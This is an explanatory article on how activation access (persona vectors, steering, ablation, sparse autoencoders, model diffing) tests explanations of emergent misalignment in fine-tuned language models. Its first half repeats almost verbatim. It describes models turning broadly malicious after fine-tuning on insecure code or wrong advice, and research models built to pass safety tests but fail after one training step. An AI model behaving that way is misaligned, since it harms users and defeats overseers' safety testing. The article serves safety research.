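# Explaining fine-tuning effects from inside the model: what activation access confirmed, refined or overturned

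## What can a fine-tuning API show, and what does it hide?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own customer-service replies so that it picks up the house style. A safety researcher might fine-tune the same chatbot on deliberately bad answers to find out what else changes. Some of these experiments have had odd results, such as models that become malicious far outside the subject of their training. Researchers often then propose an explanation of what happened inside the model. When the model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps it private, they work through a fine-tuning API, a service that trains the model on examples they upload and lets them query the result. They see the model's answers but not the numbers it computes to produce them, which are what their explanation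 is about.

### What training changes in a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers learned in training. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a desired reply. The training software computes a single number, the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens of that reply. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

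This procedure doesn't specify how the model should come to produce the desired replies. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, people specify how a model learns but have to find out what it learns.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of weights $W$ with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 5,000 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 5,000 columns, and $r$ is called the rank. At rank 32, LoRA trains 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million, and the addition can change the block's output along at most 32 directions. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3, with results on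 par with full fine-tuning or better.

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process all the tokens of a text. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both read the vector and add something to it:

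$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a running total that researchers call the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, in the residual stream and elsewhere. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

Activations contain several thousand numbers per token, too many to read one at a time. Researchers can still analyse them because some properties of a text or of the model's behaviour correspond to a direction, a vector in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the property shows, and adding the vector to the activations can shift the model's behaviour towards that property. Barez and colleagues call this picture "a useful approximation" and list counterexamples, including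 properties that have a curved shape in activation space or are spread over several interacting parts of it.

### What the customer gets

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is closing to new training jobs in January 2027, is a fair example of a fine-tuning API. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations and names a base model. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists the remaining choices, which are the training method (supervised, preference-based or reinforcement), the batch size, a multiplier on the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. The customer gets back an identifier for querying the new model, snapshots from the last three passes, and figures for loss and token accuracy. For some models, the customer can also request the log probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives,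 as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes.

The developer keeps the weights, activations and gradients. The customer usually does not learn the training method either. OpenAI's settings, for example, include no choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. But Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that its service, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, uses LoRA, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an "adapter size" that the customer can set to control how many parameters are trained.

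Whether an API uses LoRA or full fine-tuning can matter a good deal, so customers need to know which it was. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 samples of insecure code, using each method. Across four repeats, the LoRA version gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned version 0.3%. An API customer who got either result without being told the method would not know whether it came from the data or the method.

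*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) grades access from black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs) through degrees of grey-box access to white-box, which includes access to weights, activations and gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. Customers of a fine-tuning API don't fit neatly on this scale because they can change the weights but can't see them. For explaining what fine-tuning changed, the distinction that matters is between black-box access, which means seeing only outputs and perhaps token probabilities, and activation access, which means being able to read and alter activations while the model processes text.

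### Three explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a well-behaved chatbot to write insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to questions about boredom, money or politics. This happened with GPT-4o, and researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. At least three things could have gone on inside:

- Amplification. The model had learned to represent harmful characters from the text it first trained on, and fine-tuning turned one of them up.
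- Erosion. Fine-tuning wore away the safety training, and what remains is closer to the raw model underneath.
- Leakage. The model learned a narrow rule, something like "give the user a flawed answer", and the rule spilled over into conversations that have nothing to do with code.

All three accounts predict harmful answers outside the training subject, and all three are compatible with a model that gets worse as the share of bad examples grows but writes as fluently as before. The content of the answers doesn't clearly separate the accounts, because their predictions overlap. In the simplest case, a villain volunteers malice, a model without safety training mostly goes along with bad requests, and a leaked rule produces sabotaged advice that resembles the sabotaged code. But a villain also goes along with bad requests, and a model that has lost its safety training may well voice a villain,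 since it was trained on plenty of fiction and internet arguments. If the leaked rule is as broad as "harm the user", it is hard to say what output would distinguish it from a harmful character.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning shifts a model's character, partly because the fine-tuned models keep their general capabilities. That is decent evidence against a fourth explanation, that the models have become incompetent. It is little evidence against erosion, because a model can lose its safety training and remain competent.

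The difficulty is a general one. Two models with identical outputs can compute them in quite different ways, and Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a strict version of this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Their construction takes two successive layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, multiplies the first by an invertible matrix $A$ and the second by its inverse. The two changes cancel:

$$W_2A^{-1}AW_1x = W_2W_1x$$

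Every input $x$ gives the same output as before, so querying cannot tell the models apart, but they respond differently to further training. A model with two layers, each reduced to a single number, shows why. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 0.1 and 60. For a small training step, the change in the product is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 in the first case and about 3,600 in the second. The same training example therefore changes the second model's product about 277 times as much. Bakman and colleagues chose $A$ so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. They also trained real language models that pass standard safety tests but fail them after one such step.

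These are models that somebody built to deceive a test, so they say nothing about how often ordinary fine-tuning produces lookalikes. An API customer also has a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the model again and watch what happens, though each run tests only the one dataset. With activation access the toy models differ at a glance: for an input of 1, the number between the layers is 2 in one and 0.1 in the other. What that difference is for, the number alone does not reveal. An internal measurement needs a hypothesis to test, and amplification, erosion and leakage supply some:

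| Explanation | Expected change in activations | Expected result of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Movement along a direction for harmful characters that existed before fine-tuning | Removing the direction reduces the broad harm; adding it to the original model produces such harm |
| Erosion | Movement back towards the model as it was before safety training | Restoring what safety training had added reduces the harm; removing the harmful-character direction does little |
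| Leakage | The change behind the insecure code is also active on unrelated questions | Removing that change stops the insecure code and the broad harm together |

Drake and Eberstadt compared amplification and erosion in Qwen2.5 models. They ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and defined its drift as the difference in average activations. They then measured this drift along two axes. For amplification, they used a harmful-character axis, which runs from the average activations on well-behaved answers to the average on harmful ones. For erosion, they used an axis that represents drift back towards an unaligned base model. The two axes were nearly perpendicular, so drift along one implies almost nothing about drift along the other. Drift along the erosion axis was large, but only drift along the harmful-character axis was specific to emergent misalignment.

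That favours amplification in these models, though Drake and Eberstadt add that it does not decide between the two explanations in general. Both could be true, since a fine-tune could weaken safety training and amplify a character at the same time. Directions other than the one found may also matter. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify a real cause of a behaviour and miss the rest.

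### What experiments on outputs can rule out

Black-box experiments can rule out quite a few explanations without access to a model's activations, mainly by using control datasets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset of wrong answers had a matching one with correct answers to the same kind of questions. The wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned and the correct ones did not, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning alone explains the misalignment. This rules out the simplest erosion explanation, in which any further training wears away safety, but not the version in which only harmful data does.

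Mixing correct and incorrect data shows how much incorrect data it takes to produce misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, as Drake and Eberstadt summarise them, misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the code was incorrect, but for health advice about 25% was enough. This difference between datasets is useful to know, but I doubt it distinguishes between the three explanations.

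## What can a fine-tuning API show, and what does it hide?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own customer-service replies so that it picks up the house style. A safety researcher might fine-tune the same chatbot on deliberately bad answers to find out what else changes, and some models trained this way have become malicious far outside the subject of their training. Researchers often propose explanations of what happened inside the model. When the model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps it private, they use a fine-tuning API, a service that trains the model on uploaded examples and lets the customer query the result. They then see only the model's answers, although their explanations are about the numbers the model computes to produce them.

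### What training changes in a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token in a sequence, then software picks one, appends it and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a desired reply. The training software computes the loss, a single number that is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens of that reply. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights a little to lower the loss.

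This procedure does not specify how the model should come to produce the desired replies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a 5,000-by-5,000 block of weights $W$, for example, with $W + BA$, where $B$ is 5,000 by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by 5,000, and $r$ is called the rank. At rank 32, LoRA trains 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million, and the addition can change the block's output along at most 32 directions. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with results on par with full fine-tuning or better.

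Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process all the tokens of a text. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both read the vector and add something to it:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

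Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, in the residual stream and elsewhere. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next.

A model's activations contain several thousand numbers per token, too many to interpret one at a time. Researchers can still analyse them because some properties of a text, or of the model's behaviour, correspond to a direction, which is a vector in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property shows, and adding the vector to the activations can push the model's behaviour towards that property. Barez and colleagues call this picture "a useful approximation" and list counterexamples, including properties that spread over several interacting parts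 of the space.

### What the customer gets

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing to new training jobs in January 2027, is a reasonable example of what such an API offers. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations and names a base model. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* says the customer can also choose the training method (supervised, preference-based or reinforcement), the batch size, a multiplier on the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. The service returns an identifier for querying the new model, snapshots from the last three passes, and figures for loss and token accuracy. The customer may also be able to get the log probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives, as described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

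The developer keeps the weights, activations and gradients. The customer usually does not learn the training method either, since OpenAI's settings include no choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. However, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that Microsoft's service, which covers the closed OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, uses LoRA. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an "adapter size" setting that lets the customer control how many parameters train.

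The undisclosed training method can substantially change the result. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 samples of insecure code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Over four training runs of each, the LoRA versions gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned versions did so 0.3% of the time. An API customer who got either result would not know whether the data or the training method was responsible.

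*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) grades access from black-box (send inputs, read outputs) through degrees of grey-box access to white-box, which includes weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. API customers don't fit neatly on this scale because they can change the weights but can't see them. For explaining a change, the important distinction is between black-box access, which means seeing only outputs and perhaps token probabilities, and activation access, which means being able to read and alter activations while the model processes text.

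### Three explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a well-behaved chatbot to write insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to questions about boredom, money or politics. This happened with GPT-4o, and researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. At least three things could have gone on inside:

- Amplification. The model had learned to represent harmful characters from the text it first trained on, and fine-tuning turned one of them up.
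- Erosion. Fine-tuning wore away the safety training, and what remains is closer to the raw model underneath.
- Leakage. The model learned a narrow rule, something like "give the user a flawed answer", and the rule spilled over into conversations that have nothing to do with code.

All three accounts predict harmful answers outside the training subject, and all three are compatible with a model that gets worse as the share of bad examples grows but writes as fluently as before. The content of the answers is hard to use to tell the accounts apart, because their predictions overlap. A villain volunteers malice, but it also goes along with bad requests, as a model without safety training mostly does. A model without safety training may well produce villainous talk too, because the raw model's training text includes plenty of fiction and internet arguments. A leaked rule yields sabotaged advice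 that resembles the sabotaged code, but if the rule is broad enough ("harm the user"), it is hard to name an output that would distinguish it from a villain.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning shifts a model's character, partly because the fine-tuned models keep their general capabilities. That is decent evidence against a fourth explanation, that the models have become incompetent. It is only weak evidence against the erosion of safety training, because a model can lose that training and stay competent.

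The difficulty is a general one. Two models with identical outputs can compute them in quite different ways, and Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a strict version of this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Their construction takes two successive layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, multiplies the first by an invertible matrix $A$ and the second by its inverse. The two changes cancel:

$$W_2A^{-1}AW_1x = W_2W_1x$$

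Every input $x$ gives the same output as before, so no amount of querying can tell the models apart, but they respond differently to further training. A simple example is a model with two layers, each a single number. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 0.1 and 60. For a small training step, the change in the product is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 in the first case and about 3,600 in the second. The same training example therefore changes the product about 277 times as much in the second model. Bakman and colleagues chose $A$ so that one step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer. They also trained real language models that pass standard safety tests but misbehave after one such step.

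Those models came out of a deliberate attempt to build a hidden failure, so they give no estimate of how often ordinary fine-tuning produces lookalikes. An API customer also has a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune the model again and watch what happens, though each run tests only the one dataset. With activation access the toy models differ at a glance: for an input of 1, the number between the layers is 2 in one and 0.1 in the other. What the difference is for is another matter. A measurement of activations needs a hypothesis to test, and the three explanations supply some:

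| Explanation | Expected change in activations | Expected result of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Movement along a direction for harmful characters that existed before fine-tuning | Removing the direction reduces the broad harm; adding it to the original model produces such harm |
| Erosion | Movement back towards the model as it was before safety training | Restoring what safety training had added reduces the harm; removing the harmful-character direction does little |
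| Leakage | The change behind the insecure code is also active on unrelated questions | Removing that change stops the insecure code and the broad harm together |

Drake and Eberstadt compared the first two, amplification and erosion, on Qwen2.5 models. They fed the same fixed text to a model before and after fine-tuning and took the difference between the average activations. This difference is the model's drift, which can be measured along any given direction. For amplification, they used the direction from average activations on well-behaved answers to average activations on harmful ones. For erosion, they used an axis for the drift back towards an unaligned base model. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so movement along one implies almost nothing about movement along the other. Drift along the erosion axis was large, but only drift along the amplification direction was specific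 to emergent misalignment.

That favours amplification in these models, but Drake and Eberstadt add that it does not decide between the two explanations in general. Both could be true, since a fine-tune could weaken safety training and amplify a character at the same time. Directions other than the one found may also matter. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify a real cause of a behaviour and miss the rest.

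### What experiments on outputs can rule out

Black-box experiments can rule out many explanations without looking inside the model, mainly by using control datasets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and compared each dataset with a matching one of correct answers. The wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned and the correct ones did not, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning in itself explains the misalignment. This rules out the idea that any further training erodes safety, but it remains possible that harmful data alone does.

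Mixing correct and incorrect training data shows how much incorrect data it takes to cause misalignment. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Drake and Eberstadt, code had to be about 75% incorrect, but health advice only about 25%. This difference between datasets is useful to know, but a threshold is consistent with any of the three explanations.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the training, it scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of bad answers in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version. This model had no refusal training to erode, so such erosion is not necessary for the effect, though it might still contribute in the ordinary model. The experiment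 did not require access to activations, but it did require a model that OpenAI does not offer to API customers.

Changing the prompt can also help test an explanation. The fully fine-tuned models had a low rate of harmful answers, possibly because they answered many ordinary questions with code, which might leave a harmful character little chance to show. Drake and Eberstadt checked this on the coding variant of Qwen2.5-32B by asking it to reason step by step before answering. With their plain prompt format, the share of coherent prose answers rose from 26% to 88%, and 2 of 114 such answers were misaligned, compared with 0 of 38 without this instruction. This was a single training run, but it makes it much less plausible that the code was hiding a harmful character.

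Such experiments settle causal claims about factors outside the model: which ingredient of the data produces the behaviour, whether an earlier stage of training is necessary, and which prompts bring the behaviour out. These claims concern the system people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A pattern in the activations carries no such guarantee, since it may have no effect on the output. Internal work also depends on observing behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt could compute their harmful-character direction only after a second language model had sorted the answers into harmful and well-behaved.

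A model's outputs cannot show whether it already represented a harmful character before fine-tuning, or whether the same internal change causes both bad medical advice and bad code. Testing can reveal misbehavior, but a model that passes every test may still misbehave on prompts nobody tried.

### Two routes to the activations

The developer can study the closed model itself. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, so their evidence comes from the same model in which outsiders had found the effect. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because they have neither the weights nor the activations. Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on a developer's model without being able to copy its parameters.

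Researchers can also repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Drake and Eberstadt, both at the University of Oxford, trained their LoRA models on a single GPU and needed eight larger ones for full fine-tuning. They could also vary things that an API keeps fixed, including the training method, and other groups can check the result. But the effect has to appear in the open model, where it may be weaker. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers roughly 20% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt followed the original recipe on the coding variant of Qwen2.5-32B, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned. Anyone who explains this smaller effect still has to argue that the larger effect in GPT-4o has the same cause.

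## How is a change inside a fine-tuned model found and tested?

Fine-tuning may change a model's activations in ways that don't affect its behaviour. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations while a model is running and see whether its answers change. Most of the mathematics is averaging, subtraction and dot products, and an invented model with two numbers in its residual stream is enough to show how the tools work.

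### Measuring the shift

The usual starting point is the model's drift, or mean activation difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of texts, $h(x)$ is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token when the model processes text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. Both models have to process the same text, or part of the difference would come from the words. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give both models the same neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and take $h$ at the tag that opens the assistant's reply. If the text includes an answer, researchers feed both models the same finished answer instead of letting each write its own.

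Suppose the original model's activation is (1, 0) and the tuned model's is (1.2, 1.1). Then $\Delta$ = (0.2, 1.1). The second number has changed more, but we can't tell from the subtraction how that number relates to behaviour. To work that out, the researcher needs a direction whose meaning is at least roughly known.

A persona vector, such as the harmful-character direction that Drake and Eberstadt used, is one. The same subtraction of averages works for any character trait:

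$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[h \mid \text{trait}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h \mid \text{no trait}\right]$$

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds a vector for altruism in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Each question has one response meant to be altruistic and one meant not to be. A second language model rates every response from 0 to 100, and a pair is used only if the first response scores at least 50 and the second scores less. The researchers average Qwen's activations over all the tokens of each response, take the difference within each pair and average the differences. They do this at every layer, then pick one where the vector has stable effects, here layer 20 of 28. The vector captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of responses. If the altruistic responses were also longer or warmer in tone, the vector would partly reflect those differences too.

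When $v$ has length 1, the dot product $h \cdot v$ is the projection of the activation $h$ onto $v$, or how far the activation lies in that direction. If the persona vector in the two-number model is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the original activation has a projection of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The tuned activation has a projection of 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.1 × 0.8 = 1.6, so fine-tuning has moved it one unit towards the trait.

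A raw projection can mislead when two training runs differ in how much they change overall, since a large shift may have a sizeable component in almost any direction. The remedy is to divide by the length of the whole shift, which gives the cosine of the angle between the shift and the persona vector:

$$\cos(\Delta, v) = \frac{\Delta \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In the invented model this is 1/1.12, or about 0.89. The correction changed how Drake and Eberstadt's two models compared. Their rank-1 LoRA model had moved 15.1 units towards the misaligned persona, and their fully fine-tuned model had moved a similar distance, 16.1 units, away from it. But the fully fine-tuned model had drifted about 1.75 times as far in total, so its cosine was only −0.10, compared with +0.17 for the LoRA model.

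A probe is another way of finding a direction. Instead of subtracting averages, the researcher trains a simple classifier on activations labelled with the property of interest:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ matches the labels, and the resulting $w$ is the direction. In the example, a probe with $w = v$ and $b = -1.1$ would put the original and tuned activations on opposite sides of the line. An accurate probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but the model itself may not use it.

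### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations at some layer, usually at every token, and lets the rest of the computation run as normal:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the trait. Ablation removes the component along $v$ altogether:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the tuned model this gives (0.24, −0.18), whose projection onto $v$ is zero. But the original model's projection was 0.6, so ablation has not put things back as they were. It has pushed the model below the level it had before anyone fine-tuned it. Zero is an arbitrary value here, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes how this can mislead. Zeroing a direction may throw the model into a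 state it never normally reaches, so that its predictions get much worse and the direction looks important, when replacing the component with a typical value would have done little harm. The paper therefore substitutes the average $\bar{h}$ over a dataset:

$$h' = h + \left((\bar{h} - h) \cdot v\right)v$$

With a fine-tuned model there is an even better reference value, namely what the original model computes on the same text. Blank and colleagues put that component back and leave everything perpendicular to $v$ alone:

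$$h' = h_{\text{tuned}} + \left((h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{tuned}}) \cdot v\right)v$$

This undoes what fine-tuning changed along $v$ and nothing else. The invented model gives these values:

| State of the model | Activation | Projection onto $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned | (1.2, 1.1) | 1.6 |
| Original, steered with $\alpha$ = 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuned, component along $v$ set to zero | (0.24, −0.18) | 0 |
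| Fine-tuned, original component restored | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 |

Restoring the component along $v$ gives (0.6, 0.3) rather than the original (1, 0). The shift of (0.2, 1.1) consists of one step along $v$, (0.6, 0.8), plus a perpendicular remainder of (−0.4, 0.3), which changes along $v$ cannot affect. For the same reason, steering the original model along $v$ by the full measured amount does not reproduce the tuned model.

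If the effect of fine-tuning is the change in activations, we can use the Pythagorean theorem to calculate how much of it one direction explains. The squared length of the shift is 1.25, of which the step along $v$ contributes 1 and the remainder 0.25, so $v$ accounts for 80%. The share was far smaller in Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA models trained on insecure code. The cosine between the drift and the persona direction was between 0.11 and 0.15, so that direction accounts for roughly 1–2% of the squared drift.

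Usually, though, the effect people have in mind is a behaviour, and then how the model behaves at (0.6, 0.3) matters more than the share of the drift along $v$. A small component could cause most of the harmful answers while the rest of the drift affects formatting or code writing. If the harmful answers stop at (0.6, 0.3), they depended on the change along $v$, and the remainder is not enough to produce them by itself. If half of them persist, $v$ explains about half of the effect at that layer, not all of it. The remainder may also have effects that the test doesn't measure, such as helping to sustain the insecure code that the model was trained to write.

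### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

To build a persona vector, a researcher has to name the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a large set of candidate directions without anyone having to guess. It is a small separate network that takes an activation, computes a non-negative number $f_i$ for each of its features, and uses these numbers to rebuild the activation as a sum:

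$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training pushes the network to rebuild activations accurately while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, only 64 of which are active on any one token. People work out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

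A feature's activation can differ from the projection onto its direction. Suppose an SAE for the two-number model has the features $d_1$ = (1, 0) and $d_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), with $b$ = 0. The original activation is then 1 × $d_1$. The persona feature $d_2$ is off, and the projection of 0.6 onto its direction comes entirely from the overlap between the two features. After fine-tuning, the activation is 0.375 × $d_1$ + 1.375 × $d_2$, so the persona feature has risen from 0 to 1.375. Both descriptions of the change are correct, but the persona feature appears to have switched on only in the one based on feature activations.

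Such a description may be unreliable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an SAE finds one sparse reconstruction of the activations, which may not be the only one. They also cite evidence that automatically written feature descriptions can score well on random structure. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so substituting it for the model's activations would change the model's behaviour even if no features were removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this problem by adding the reconstruction error back after removing features. This is equivalent to subtracting only $f_i d_i$ from the original activation for each removed feature.

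Model diffing uses an SAE to search for what fine-tuning changed. Wang and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Run the same test prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model. For each feature, average its activation over all tokens and prompts in each model, leaving out the system message, and subtract: $\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{orig}}$.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased. Wang and colleagues kept the top 1,000.
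3. Steer the original model with each candidate and measure the behaviour. They first added every candidate at one fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. The 40 that produced the most misalignment went through a finer sweep from 0.05 to 0.75, and the ten strongest made the final list. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction then tested whether the same features could suppress the behaviour.
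4. Interpret the features that work, by reading the documents on which they are most active.

Interpretation comes last, so a feature with a dull or puzzling description is still tested by steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, read the descriptions first. They read those of the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, then chose about 30 per model to steer. This saves much computation but can miss an important feature whose description is unhelpful.

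The method also depends on some conditions. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model and could apply it to the fine-tuned versions because a brief fine-tune leaves most representations unchanged. They suggest that longer training may call for crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features from both models. They also knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked features using the training examples instead of those prompts, the four most relevant features were still in the top 100, but the steering step still relied on a test for the misbehaviour.

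### From a change to a cause

A feature that rises during fine-tuning may be a cause of the new behaviour, a by-product of it, or a response to something earlier in the model that drives both. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, an earlier layer could be producing both the activations and the refusal. The size of the increase is also a poor guide to whether a feature is a cause, since it did not correlate with how well a feature steered Vetter and colleagues' models.

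Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They told the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked its SAE features by how closely each lined up with the direction of an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones did, so selecting features by the probe alone would have favored those with less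 effect on the model's answers.

Steering can give stronger evidence. If adding a vector to the original model produces the behaviour, the vector is sufficient for it, at least on the prompts tested. But the fine-tuned model may still produce the behaviour in a different way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a vector can bypass the computation that would normally produce the behaviour. The steering strength also matters, and researchers often set it high to get a clear effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues steer at twice a feature's peak activation so that the results are easy to judge.

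Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared such pushes with the changes in activation that occur naturally. They gave a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the Spanish words shuffled, and used a steering vector to restore the correct translations. They did the same with a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense. They also measured how far the activation moves when the model sees unshuffled examples instead. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as this natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Scaled down to natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. The comparison covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. Still, it suggests that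 studies of fine-tuning should compare the steering strength with the measured shift along the same direction. In the two-number model, $\alpha$ = 1 matches the shift exactly. If the behaviour appeared only at $\alpha$ = 30, the direction would be capable of producing it, but this would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had produced it that way.

Removal tests whether a direction is necessary. If restoring the original component in the fine-tuned model stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that component, though possibly only because the model needs it to give any sensible answer. If the behaviour continues, the component may still contribute to it. Either of two directions may be enough to sustain the behaviour, so removing only one would not stop it. A sparse autoencoder also often splits one concept across several features, so removing one feature may have very little effect.

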